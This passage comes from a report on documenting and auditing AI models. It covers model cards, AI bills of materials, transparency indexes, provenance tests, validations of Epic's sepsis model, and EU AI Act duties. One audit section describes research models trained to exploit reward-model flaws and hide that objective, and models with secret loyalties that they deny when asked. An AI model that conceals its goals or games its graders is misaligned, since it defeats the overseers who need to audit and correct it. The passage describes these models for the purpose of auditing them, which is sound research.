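Mitchell and colleagues, then at Google, proposed model cards in 2019. A card is only a page or two long and should state the model's purpose, the uses to avoid, and the test results, with separate results for different groups of people. The auditor might learn from the card that the vendor had tested the model only on personal loans, although the bank now also uses it for small businesses. The old test results would also give a baseline for measuring drift. But a page or two leaves little room for the options the developers rejected, and Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged that a card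 is only as reliable as the person who writes it.

In 2018, Hind and colleagues designed the FactSheet to describe a whole AI service, which may combine several models behind one interface. They modelled it on the declarations of conformity that suppliers in telecommunications and transport issue for their products. A FactSheet also covers security, safety and how the service should respond in untested situations. It would suit a bank that bought a complete lending service without seeing the separate models. Hind and colleagues' examples were for invented services, so they show what a good FactSheet looks like but not what a real supplier would agree to write.

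### Bills of materials

A bill of materials lists the parts that go into a product. Manufacturers use one to record sub-assemblies, and software companies use them to identify which of their programs contain a component that has turned out to be unsafe. If a court ruled that a data broker had collected certain credit records illegally, a bank with a machine-readable list of the datasets used in its loan model could check in seconds whether those records were among them. A model card might contain the same information, but a person would have to read the card to find it.

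*Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025) identifies two widely adopted formats for software: SPDX, which the Linux Foundation developed, and CycloneDX, from the software security organisation OWASP. Both are formal standards, but the paper argues that they don't yet cover everything that matters about an AI system. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman report in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) that both have begun to add fields for AI.

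In May 2026, governments agreed on the minimum such a document should contain. The list from the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) has seven parts, covering the document itself, the system as a whole, models, datasets, infrastructure, security and performance. The entry for a model should give its producer, version, licence, known limitations and lineage, meaning the earlier model it came from. It should also include a hash, a short code that software computes from a file and that changes if the file changes. The auditor in 2036 could use the hash to confirm that the bank is running exactly the weights the document describes.

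If nobody knows which version of a model a system uses, the documentation should record the version as unknown. It would help to record other gaps too. In DUO's case, a one-line note from 2010 could have settled whether anyone had ever done a risk analysis.

The G7 list is voluntary, and in *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), the French cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, expects it to change as the technology develops. ANSSI's counterparts in other countries helped write the list, mainly so that organisations could track security flaws. A document that serves this purpose well may still contain little about, for example, how the vendor decided which borrowers counted as having repaid.

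In July 2026, the American cybersecurity agency CISA and agencies from several other countries published *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, which sets a similar minimum for software in general. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on minimum elements for a software bill of materials* explains that it replaces an American list from 2021 and applies to AI software too. It also advises organisations that buy software to request these documents. The bank would do well to ask for them in 2026, while the vendor still exists.

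### How complete real documents are

In October 2022, Hugging Face hosted 74,970 models, of which 32,111 had a model card. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) used keywords to check which sections these cards contained. Training was covered most often, in 74.3% of cards. Only 17.4% had a section on limitations, and 15.4% had one on evaluation. Among the 100 most downloaded models, 39% had a section on limitations and 47% had one on evaluation.

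Limitations sections were not always informative. In the top 100, about 89% of them included a disclaimer, such as a warning not to use the model in production. Across all cards, 30% of limitations sections discussed problems with the data, so only about one card in twenty did so.

Liang and colleagues also added detailed cards to 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. One of the researchers, who worked at Hugging Face, wrote the cards, which averaged almost 600 words and took about 40 minutes each, so lack of time is a poor excuse for having no card. Downloads of these models then rose moderately compared with those of similar models. But the researcher had not built the models, so the cards could cover only what an outsider can find out.

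Popular models now almost always have a model card. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined the 500 most downloaded open-weight foundation models (those whose weights anyone can download) on Hugging Face and found cards for 498. Other models on the site still often lack one. *Cataloguing Hugging Face Models to Software Engineering Activities* (2025) reports that more than 31% of the models it examined had no card in March 2025.

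The popular models' cards also have gaps. Chae and colleagues found safety information in 75.2% of cases, but they searched for keywords, so a card may have counted just for mentioning a safety topic. Typical cards warn that a model may produce harmful content but don't describe how anyone tested for it or when the safeguards fail. They also rarely disclose whether the developers trained the model on another model's output. Without this information, an auditor who finds a bias may be unable to tell whether it came from the developer's own data or from the other model.

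How much a card covered depended largely on which company made the model. Within the top 500, the number of downloads made practically no difference. Developers evidently don't write more when they have many users, perhaps because most users never need the missing details.

*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) reports better coverage. In its sample of 100 cards, more than 90% covered evaluation metrics, and about 60% described unsuitable uses. The first figure is far above the 15.4% that Liang and colleagues found for evaluation sections, but the samples and definitions differ, so cards have probably not improved by that much.

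Bills of materials do no better when software compiles them from what developers have published. Erfan and colleagues ran an OWASP tool on the pages of 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads each. The bills scored an average of 54.31 out of 100 for completeness, but this overstates how much an auditor would learn, because every bill earned 20 points for required fields such as its own serial number. The average score for data, limitations, intended use and similar matters was about six out of 30. Only 39% of the bills named a dataset, and 17% named a technical limitation. Nearly all included a description of the model, but all except 211 of these descriptions were placeholder text.

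The tool caused some of these gaps. It found no stated intended use for any of the models, although Liang and colleagues had found many cards that state one. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that weaknesses in the tool may have affected their results. Still, some developers clearly documented more than others. Among models whose pages linked to a research paper, 65% named a dataset, compared with 35% of the rest.

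Liang, Chae, Erfan and their colleagues all measured what the documents contained but did not check whether it was true, so a card that named the wrong dataset would have counted as complete.

### What the largest developers disclose

The best evidence on large AI companies comes from *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), which scored 13 developers on 100 questions about how they build their main model, what the model is like and how people use it. A developer got a point for each question it answered adequately in public.

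The average score in the 2025 index was 40.69, down from 58 in 2024. But 55 of the questions were new and some of the old ones had become stricter, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that companies had become much more secretive. Also, only seven companies prepared their own reports, down from 14 the year before, and those that did tended to score higher. Disclosure did decline in some cases. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not.

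Companies scored lowest on questions about their training data's properties, such as its size, languages and subject matter. They averaged 15%, and eight of the 13 scored zero. None adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it used. Without this information, an auditor can't tell whether a model did well on a test because it had the ability or because its training data included the answers. Six companies, including Google, OpenAI and Amazon, scored zero on a group of questions about the model itself, such as its size and which other models it derives from. Wan and colleagues say that many of these companies publish model cards or technical reports, but that these documents generally leave out such basic information.

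IBM scored 95 on the index, including every point for data and computing, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Secrecy is therefore partly a choice, although IBM sells mainly to businesses, as the more open companies tended to do. Copyright lawsuits also give developers a reason not to describe their data.

The models in the index were the companies' flagships in May 2025, and newer ones have since appeared. The index covers only public information, so a large customer may be able to learn more under a contract. But an auditor ten years later may find that the contract has expired and that nobody kept what the developer sent.

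### The visibility score

Barclay and colleagues wanted a single number for how much a user or auditor can find out about a model's origins. They adapted a method that Caridi and colleagues devised for manufacturing, in which managers rate the information they receive about each part of their supply chain. In the adapted version, the assessor rates the information about each contribution of data or human work to a model. The 2019 paper's example has three contributions: a data source, a curator who labels the data, and an engineer who trains and tests the model. The labelled dataset gets no rating of its own because it results from the first two.

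The assessor reads the available documents and rates each contribution from 1 to 4 in three respects:

| Rating | Quantity | Accuracy | Freshness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Too little to be useful | Provably wrong | No updates at all |
| 2 | Some gaps | Probably wrong | Out of date |
| 3 | Enough to inspire confidence | Probably right | Updates after every change |
| 4 | Enough to check the claims | Proven and open to checking | Live checks possible |

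If contribution $k$ has ratings $q_k$ for quantity, $a_k$ for accuracy and $f_k$ for freshness, its score is

$$v_k = \sqrt{q_k \times \sqrt{a_k \times f_k}}$$

The inner square root combines accuracy and freshness into a measure of quality, and the outer one combines quality with quantity. The result always lies between 1 and 4. The model's score is the mean over all $M$ contributions:

$$V = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=1}^{M} v_k$$

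The 2019 paper applies this to four invented cases, with the ratings in the order quantity, accuracy, freshness:

| Model | Data source | Curator and engineer (each) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-house, new | 4, 4, 4 | 4, 4, 4 | 4.00 |
| In-house, some years later | 3, 2, 3 | 3, 3, 3 | 2.90 |
| From outside, poorly documented | 1, 2, 1 | 1, 2, 1 | 1.19 |
| From outside, well documented | 4, 3, 3 | 4, 3, 3 | 3.46 |

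In the second case, the staff have moved on and the organisation now doubts what it knows about its data. The data source scores $\sqrt{3 \times \sqrt{2 \times 3}} \approx 2.71$. The curator and the engineer score 3 each, so the mean of the three scores is 2.90.

Barclay and colleagues regard the 1.19 as a warning not to let such a model become critical to a business. They conclude from the other figures that a well-documented external model can be more transparent over several years than a poorly documented in-house one. DUO's experience with its own profile makes this quite believable.

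### Ratings for two real models

In 2020 the researchers rated two models from public collections. One was a copy of GoogleNet, a neural network that classifies images, on a site called ModelHub. The site's maintainers had taken the copy from another project, but their link to the source was dead.

The original pictures scored only 1.31. Software had gathered them from internet search results, and nobody could check them all. The researchers who turned the pictures into a labelled dataset documented their procedure well and scored 3.22. ModelHub's maintainers, who took the engineer's place in the calculation, scored 3.13 despite the dead link. The original GoogleNet was documented thoroughly enough that someone could, in principle, compare it with the copy. The mean of the three scores is 2.56.

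The dead link lowered the maintainers' freshness rating to 2. A rating of 3 would have raised the model's overall score by only 0.11. The link would have mattered much more than that to an auditor who needed to establish where the copy came from.

The other model was DistilBERT, a smaller version of the language model BERT, on the site PyTorch Hub. The team that made it got the highest rating in every respect, having published its code and a paper. The model scored 3.12 even though outsiders couldn't reassemble its training data. The original release of one main source, a collection of books, was no longer publicly available, and nobody had documented exactly how the developers obtained the other, the text of Wikipedia.

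Barclay and colleagues note that DistilBERT was recent and that its developers were still adding documentation. The high score was therefore partly due to the developers still being around. The score would probably fall once they moved on, which is when an auditor would need the documents most.

### What the score can hide

The ratings are subjective, as Barclay and colleagues say, and different assessors would reach different results. Their first paper gave the new in-house model 4 and the poorly documented outside model 1.19. A year later, their second paper gave 3.67 and 1.31 in practically the same examples. It also rated the ageing in-house data "probably right" but out of date, whereas the first had rated it "probably wrong" but up to date. The score stayed at 2.90 because the formula multiplies the two ratings, even though these are quite different problems for an auditor.

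The formula gives quantity as much weight as accuracy and freshness together, with odd results. Take a dataset with complete documentation that its supplier constantly updates but that an auditor has proved false. Its ratings are 4, 1 and 4, so it scores

$$\sqrt{4 \times \sqrt{1 \times 4}} \approx 2.83$$

This is higher than the 2.71 for the old in-house data, which the organisation merely doubted.

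Averaging can also hide a gap that disqualifies a model. If nine of a model's ten contributions score 3.46 and the tenth, a dataset of unknown origin, scores 1, the mean is 3.22. Where the law requires proof that every dataset is lawful, this model fails, however good the other nine records are. An assessor could partly solve this by reporting the lowest score next to the mean, but that would not help if the documents never mentioned the dataset. It would then get no rating, and the mean would rise to 3.46.

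Caridi and colleagues gave more weight to the suppliers with the greatest effect on the whole, while Barclay and colleagues weighted all contributions equally as a first step. Barclay and colleagues suggest that an engineer may deserve more weight than someone who labels simple data, and that rating every member of a large crowd of labellers may be unnecessary. Somebody must therefore decide how finely to divide the work, and a developer could raise an equally weighted average by listing many well-documented minor contributors separately.

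The well-documented outside model scores 3.46 if the supplier updates its documents whenever something changes. If the supplier never updates them, freshness falls to 1 and the score to 2.63, below the 2.90 for the old in-house model. A fair comparison between buying and building would score both models after they have aged.

A high score also gives no assurance about the software a deployer runs. In the GoogleNet example, Barclay and colleagues accept that the documents for an original model still hold for a converted copy if the conversion is trustworthy or people can compare the two. OxRec's published papers would probably have earned it a good score, but they did not match the probation service's program.

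Barclay and colleagues present the score chiefly as a way to compare models and encourage better documentation. They did not test whether models with high scores are easier to audit. They hoped to replace some of the judgements with objective measures. For example, software could estimate a dataset's freshness by checking whether anyone still maintains it. Until then, an auditor would probably learn more from the separate ratings than from their mean, because a low rating at least shows which contribution needs investigating.

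### Credentials for contributors

The highest rating for accuracy requires evidence that others can check, not just the supplier's word. The vendor of the loan model may have written in 2026 that a qualified engineer trained it, but by 2036 the auditor may be unable to find the vendor or the engineer. Barclay and colleagues wanted to solve this with verifiable credentials, which are digitally signed statements about a person or thing. A university could sign a statement that the engineer had passed a course, and an auditor could check the signature without contacting the engineer or the vendor. They hoped that such checks could run automatically and still protect the engineer's privacy.

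This was only a plan in the 2019 paper. By 2020 they had begun investigating it in separate work on certifying the origins of scientific datasets, and they intended to combine credentials with a bill of materials. They also proposed a system to notify users if a dataset later turned out to be corrupt or biased. These notifications would be at least as valuable as the credentials, because the bank could act on the problem years before an auditor arrived.

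Others have since applied signatures to training. Erfan and colleagues describe AIBoMGen, a tool that produces a signed bill of materials, including details of the datasets, while a model is training. Another system, AICert, uses secure hardware to tie a model to the data and settings used to train it. With records like these, a vendor could not easily claim later that it had used different data.

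A signature shows who made a statement and that nobody has altered it since, but the statement may still be false. A qualification doesn't show that its holder made good decisions on a particular project, either. The engineer behind the loan model might have had excellent credentials and still have dropped every applicant with no recorded income. If the documents don't mention that decision, the auditor can discover its effects only by testing the model.

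## What auditors lack without the developers, and what testing can recover

The auditor who examines the bank's loan model in 2036 has the model, the bank's staff and whatever documents the vendor left behind, but can't interview the developers, as an auditor normally could. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) lists interviews among the ways external auditors gather evidence, along with datasets, documents and system logs. The table shows what this auditor needs to know and how far tests can make up for the developers' absence.

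| Question | Evidence needed | Who held it | Can tests replace it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which version is this? | Version number, hash of the weights | Developer, vendor | Partly, if there is another copy to compare it with |
| What was it trained on? | The data, or a list of sources and exclusions | Developer, data supplier | Only in fragments |
| Was the data lawfully obtained? | Licences, contracts, records of consent | Data supplier, developer | No |
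| What was it meant for? | Design documents, the original order | Developer, first customer | No |
| Which weaknesses were known? | Internal test results, fault reports | Developer | Tests can find weaknesses, but not who knew about them |
| Why these inputs? | Notes on the options considered | Individual developers, often only in memory | No, though tests can show what each input does |
| Does it work here? | Predictions and real outcomes for local people | Deployer | Yes, for the most part |

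The developers could never have answered the last question for the bank, because they didn't have its customers' repayment records. For the other questions, the auditor depends on what the developers wrote down. Verma and colleagues report that people in the industry tend to see documentation, especially of data, as optional and time-consuming, since developers often work on several projects at once.

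### Querying the model

With black-box access, an auditor chooses inputs, sends them to the model and records the outputs. For the loan model, the auditor could take 500 real applications, change only the postcode in each, and measure how the scores change. The auditor would then know how much the scores changed, but not why.

Farley and Lansang (2025), in *AI Auditing*, give an invented example of an insurer that advertises the fairest possible rates and then gets complaints. An auditor writes test applications, guided partly by the complaints, and finds that customers in certain parts of town consistently get higher quotes. But those areas might have more accidents, so the quotes alone don't settle whether the prices are unfair. The auditor finds the cause only by examining the insurer's systems and development practices. The model relies on old data from a time when unusually many young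 drivers lived in those areas.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum for an informative audit, because it provides evidence about the actual system. The same method works on any kind of model, and it lets auditors try situations that haven't come up yet, which documents can't do. But an auditor also needs to know what the right output should be, which OxRec's inspectors could work out from the published formula.

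Queries can also miss rare faults. Suppose the loan model badly misjudges one applicant in 1,000, and the auditor tests $n$ applications drawn at random from those the bank receives. The chance that none of them shows the fault is

$$(1 - 0.001)^n$$

With 1,000 test applications, the chance that none of them triggers the mistake is about 37%. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 3,000 applications, and the auditor must still recognise the mistake when it appears. The calculation also assumes that future applicants will resemble those in the test. If the bank starts lending to a new kind of customer, the 3,000 tests provide little reassurance about them.

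Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) point out in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that querying a model can prove that a failure exists but, without further assumptions, can't prove that there are none. Queries are particularly unreliable for finding backdoors, which are hidden triggers that somebody has planted in a model. A developer who knows the test questions can also adjust the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

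A language model's explanation of why it gave an answer is a poor substitute for asking the developers. Casper and colleagues cite evidence that such explanations tend not to match how the model reached its answer.

### Levels of access

Casper and colleagues distinguish four kinds of access:

| Access | What the auditor gets | What the auditor can do |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Outputs for chosen inputs | Run test sets and try to provoke failures |
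| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probabilities behind an answer | Search for failures more efficiently |
| White-box | Weights and internal activity, with the ability to retrain | Calculate which inputs cause failures, study how the model represents things, look for dormant abilities |
| Outside-the-box | Code, training data, documents, the developer's own test results | Trace faults to data or decisions, and choose better tests |

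An auditor doing white-box inspection needs the model's weights and the code to run them. Even if the loan model is a neural network, software can calculate how the score would respond to a slight change in each input. It can then use these responses to search for an application that the model gets badly wrong, which is much faster than guessing. This works less well on language models, because words can't change by tiny amounts the way a pixel's brightness can.

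White-box access can also provide evidence that a fault is absent. Casper and colleagues imagine an auditor who wants to know whether a language model panders to its users' politics. An auditor who can only query the model has to collect conversations and look for pandering. An auditor who can see the model's internal activity can also train a simple classifier to predict from it whether a user is conservative or liberal. If no classifier can do this, the model probably won't pander in this way, because it doesn't seem to represent the user's politics. But methods for interpreting models are still imperfect, and one classifier's failure may only mean that the auditor chose the wrong one.

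Developers often train harmful abilities out of a language model, but a small amount of further training can bring them back. An auditor can also test for this by fine-tuning a copy of the model on a few examples. The result would matter to a deployer who plans to adapt the model.

None of this shows why the developers built the model as they did, but outside-the-box information can help. If an unrepresentative group of people rated the training examples, an auditor who knows this can test for that group's biases. An auditor who has the developers' test results can concentrate on what they didn't test. Researchers who examined widely used training datasets found hateful material and child abuse content that others had overlooked. Casper and colleagues also count technical help from the developers as outside-the-box access, and auditors lose this help first when the developers leave.

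Companies worry that auditors might leak their models. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run their tools on the company's servers without copying the weights, or having them work on site, as international inspectors do at nuclear facilities. Both arrangements work only if the developer is still in business. The bank in the example has its own copy of the weights, so it can give auditors white-box access even after the vendor has closed, but it can share the vendor's internal test results only if it asked for them before then.

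### The search for a hidden objective

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment on how access affects an audit. The researchers first trained a language model on invented documents about flaws in reward models, the automated graders that developers use in training. One supposed flaw was that the graders gave higher scores to recipes containing chocolate. The researchers then rewarded the model for exploiting some of these flaws. It learned to pursue high scores from the graders, even by exploiting flaws it had only read about, and to conceal this objective.

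Four teams that knew nothing about the objective then investigated the model. The three teams with access to the weights and training data found the objective, while the fourth, which could only query the model, did not. The successful teams' methods included searching the training data, provoking unusual behaviour, and using sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into patterns that are easier to interpret.

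This supports Casper and colleagues, but only four teams took part. The unsuccessful team lacked both the weights and the data, so the result doesn't show which of the two mattered more. The training data also contained documents that described the supposed flaws outright. A search of the loan model's training data probably wouldn't find anything so explicit.

Researchers have since tried to automate such audits. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes an AI agent that investigated the same model and found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts. The success rate rose to 42% when another agent combined the findings of many separate investigations.

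*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to 56 language models. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret political loyalty, and did not disclose it when asked. An AI agent investigated the models with different sets of tools. It did best with tools that only needed to query the model, particularly those that used other models to write varied prompts. White-box tools sometimes helped, but several tools that worked well on their own did not make the agent more successful.

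These results weaken the case that auditors always need to look inside a model. An agent can try far more prompts than a human team, which may make up for some of the missing access. But the researchers had planted all of these behaviours, so they knew there was something to find and could check the answer. An auditor of a real model doesn't know whether there is anything to find, and may have no way to confirm a suspicion without the developers.

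### Testing which model another was derived from

If a deployer doesn't know where its model came from, an auditor can sometimes find out by comparing the model with others it may have been derived from. Unlike a check that a hosted model matches a trusted copy, this test must still work after somebody has deliberately changed the model.

Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, start from the fact that training begins with random numbers, which leave traces in the finished weights. Two models that started from separate random numbers shouldn't resemble each other in these details. Their basic test takes the weights of two models with the same architecture and works as follows:

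1. Measure how similar the two sets of weights are.
2. Make many copies of one model with its internal units in a different order. The order has no effect on what the model does, and training could just as easily have produced any of these copies.
3. Count how many of the copies are at least as similar to the other model as the original is.

If $k$ of $T$ copies are at least as similar, the probability of so close a match by chance is

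$$p = \frac{k + 1}{T + 1}$$

If none of 99 copies matches as well as the original, $p$ is 0.01. The researchers tested all 210 pairs of 21 open-weight models and correctly identified every related pair. They designed a second test for models whose owners have changed the architecture or tried to disguise the origin, but it doesn't give an exact probability.

An auditor without the weights can still test whether one model was derived from another by comparing their outputs. Nikolic, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, give the same prompts to the suspected descendant, its possible parent and a set of unrelated models. If the suspect's outputs match the possible parent's significantly more often than they match those of the unrelated models, it is probably a descendant. On more than 600 models, 90–95% of the links the test reported were real, and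 it found 80–90% of the real links. The largest of these models had four billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

A third test works only if the developer kept a record of the order of the training examples, which is easy to do. Language models tend to memorize examples from late in their training better than earlier ones. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) therefore checks whether a suspect model's memorization of the examples follows the order in which the original model was trained on them. If the developer shuffled the examples at random, a clear match is very unlikely to be a coincidence. The test gave strong evidence of a link to the original model for all but six of more than 40 adapted models.

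All these tests, like the 2026 method in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees*, need candidate models to compare, so they can't identify a parent that was never published. They would also help little with a small loan model that its vendor trained from scratch. When a test succeeds, the auditor can look up the parent's documents and known faults, but still doesn't know whether the company that adapted it had permission.

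### The Epic sepsis model

Validation tests whether a model works in a particular place by comparing its predictions with what happened to the people there. It requires good records of outcomes but no access to the model's code. One of the best-known examples concerns sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors need to treat quickly.

Epic Systems sells the patient-record software that many American hospitals use. In 2018 it released a model that estimates patients' risk of sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on the University of Michigan's patients in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*. According to a summary by NHLBI, the US government's heart, lung and blood institute, they examined 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients in 2018 and 2019,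 and 2,552 of the stays involved sepsis.

The model caught 843 of these cases and missed 1,709, so its sensitivity (the share of real cases it caught) was 33%. It still raised alerts for 18% of all hospital stays, or about 6,900, and only about one in eight of those stays involved sepsis. Its AUC was only 0.63.

Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic objected to the researchers' choice of a low alert threshold. Epic said a low threshold would suit a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, while ordinary doctors and nurses would use a higher one. It added that hospitals need to tune the model before they use it, and that in Michigan the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed.

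The 183 patients are about 7% of those with sepsis, a real benefit if staff can cope with the alerts. But a higher threshold would have missed even more cases. The choice of threshold also can't explain the low AUC, because AUC measures how well the model ranks patients across all thresholds.

A better explanation is that Epic and the researchers had defined sepsis differently. One of the researchers said in University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes alone. NHLBI's summary instead describes Epic's definition as based on treatment and care. The researchers could show without Epic's help that the model did badly at Michigan, but to explain why Epic's own figures were so much better, they had to know how Epic had decided which patients had sepsis.

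Other hospitals got very different results from the same model. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside validations with AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. The studies used different methods, so the model's performance may have varied less than those figures suggest. Still, a hospital that relied on another hospital's result could have badly misjudged how well the model would work on its own patients.

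### The revised model

Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses a different type of model, a large set of decision trees, which hospitals can train on their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient encounters in four American health systems. The AUC ranged from 0.82 in Michigan to 0.92 at MetroHealth in Cleveland. The old model, running silently on the same patients, scored between 0.65 and 0.84. Epic staff had told the researchers in a video call that the new version scored 0.83 to 0.86, so this time the developer's figures roughly matched the outsiders' results.

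Even so, each hospital needed its own alert threshold. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan had to set the threshold at a score of 14, and Emory Healthcare in Atlanta at 37. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have caught fewer cases. At thresholds that caught 60% of cases, between 13% and 26% of the patients who triggered an alert had sepsis.

The study also shows how useful it is for developers to disclose a model's weaknesses. Epic had found that the scores were unreliable in a patient's first hour if there was no blood count yet, and it advised hospitals to disregard those scores. Wong and colleagues therefore excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis during that time. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases in Michigan, and the AUC of 0.82 does not cover them. An outsider could have discovered the problem, but only by thinking to separate patients by hour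 and by whether a blood count was available.

Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested the new version at Mass General Brigham, a group of hospitals in the Boston area. They ran it silently, so no clinician saw the scores. An alert may prompt a doctor to order antibiotics and cultures, and common definitions of sepsis count those orders as evidence of sepsis, so a model already in use can appear more accurate than it is. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this risk in their study, although sepsis rates at their hospitals did not change after the switch.

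Across 198,494 encounters, the AUC was 0.94, 0.89 or 0.85, depending on which of three standard definitions of sepsis the researchers used. Under the definition the hospitals had used to train the model, the AUC was 0.89 overall but only 0.75 for patients admitted through the emergency department. About two thirds of the encounters were emergency visits that ended with the patient going home, and most of these patients were presumably easy to recognise as low-risk. Someone who asks whether the model works at a hospital could therefore get quite different answers from the same data, depending on the definition of sepsis and the patients included.

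Epic is still in business, and Dutta and colleagues say that its customers can obtain full details of how it developed the model. These studies therefore show what local validation can do under good conditions. Neither was designed to show whether the alerts save lives. In August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the first model, either because they hadn't heard about the better versions or because they weren't persuaded to switch.

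### How many hospitals check

Most American hospitals that use predictive models report checking them. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) analysed a national survey for the US government. Among hospitals that used such models in 2024, 82% had evaluated at least some for accuracy, 74% had checked for bias, and 79% had evaluated or monitored models after putting them into use. The shares that had done so for all or most of their models were 71%, 57% and 58% respectively.

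These figures probably give a rather favourable picture of hospitals' checks. Only about half of hospitals answered the survey, and it doesn't show how thorough the checks were. Larger hospitals and those belonging to a group were more likely to report checks, so small independent hospitals may be relying more on what their vendors tell them. On each of the three questions, 15% to 21% of hospitals answered "don't know", although the survey asked for answers from the person who knew most about the hospital's health IT.

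In *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems*, Huang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) found that the share of hospitals unsure who had made their models rose from 1.0% in 2023 to 16.8% in 2024. A jump that large in one year may partly reflect a change in how people answered the survey. But if the 2024 figure is roughly right, about one hospital in six would not know whom to ask about a fault.

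A survey of health system leaders by the UPMC hospital group's Center for Connected Medicine and the firm KLAS Research found that 92% of organisations test AI before they deploy it, but only 44% have a dedicated data platform or test environment for checking accuracy, safety and drift (Pennic, 2026, *CCM and KLAS Research Report*). Hospitals still rely on outside suppliers for predictive models. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports that, among hospitals with predictive AI in 2025, 74% used models from the company that supplied their records software and 68% used models from other companies.

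### Whether behaviour is all that matters

Auditors may not need a model's developers to find out how well it performs, because they can test it locally. Google made a similar argument about source code in 2021, while lobbying over the EU's AI Act. It claimed that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to the code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues, who quote the claim, call it unsubstantiated, but on performance alone Google had a point. Michigan's researchers learned more about how Epic's first model performed on their patients than they could have learned from Epic's own figures. Developers can also be wrong about their models, or have reasons to describe them favorably. Even when developers are available, errors can persist. OxRec's developers were available throughout the seven years in which the Dutch probation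 service ran the wrong formulas.

For a deployer that only wants to know whether to keep using a model, recent local results should therefore usually count for more than the developers' opinion. An auditor often has to answer other questions too, such as whether the vendor had permission to use its training data. If two vendors had loan models with identical weights, but one had permission to use its training records and the other had stolen them, every test would give the same result for both models. An auditor may occasionally show that a particular record was in the training data, for example because a language model repeats it word for word, but not that the person it describes had agreed to its use.

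A model's purpose is almost as hard to recover. An auditor who compares the loan model's scores with repayment records might find that the scores predict a missed payment within a year better than a default within ten years, and guess that the vendor trained the model on missed payments. That wouldn't show whether the vendor meant the model to decide applications or only to pick out those that needed a closer look.

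Tests are more useful for assessing the choice of inputs. They can show how much worse the predictions get without the postcode, and therefore whether there is a good reason to use it now. The bank could offer this result as a new justification even if nobody remembers the old one. But if a court asks what the vendor considered when it chose the inputs, the bank can't answer with a new test.

The developers' knowledge can also affect which tests anyone thinks to run. In another of Farley and Lansang's examples, a news site buys an AI tool that adds interactive features to its articles. The tool attracts readers, and the editors gradually stop checking it closely. Then it adds a poll to a story about a woman's death, asking readers to guess how she died. The supplier knew that the tool tended to produce controversial polls. It had banned some offensive words but never checked whether this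 solved the problem, and it told the editors nothing. The supplier's conduct is invented, but the poll is based on a real one that Microsoft's software placed beside a Guardian article in 2023. The editors could have run hundreds of tests on fashion and sports stories without seeing anything wrong. If the supplier had warned them about the polls, they would have had a reason to test the tool on a story about a death.

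## What the law requires to be recorded, passed on and shown

A law can require a supplier like the one in Farley and Lansang's example to record what it knows about its product's faults before the people who know about them leave, and to pass that information on. Four sets of rules are meant to do something like this. They cover high-risk AI in the EU, banks and hospital software in the US, and hiring tools in New York City.

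| Rules | What to keep | What to pass on | What a regulator may demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Technical file for ten years, logs for at least six months | Instructions to deployers, known failure modes to some later providers | Documents, datasets and, as a last resort, source code, from the provider |
| US banking guidance (2026) | "Adequate" documentation, for no fixed period | Nothing that binds vendors | Information from the bank, under general powers to examine banks |
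| US health software rule (2024) | Current descriptions of predictive tools | 31 facts about each tool, to the hospital | Proof from the software company, as a condition of certification |
| New York City hiring law | A public summary of the latest bias audit | Nothing that binds vendors | Proof of the audit and notices, from the employer |

### The technical file under the EU's AI Act

The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024 and amended it in July 2026. Its heaviest duties concern "high-risk" systems, which include systems for uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, credit and policing, and safety components in products such as medical devices. Most of these duties fall on the "provider", which is whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into use under its own name. When several companies contribute to a system, the provider is usually the vendor of the finished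 product rather than the developer of the model inside it.

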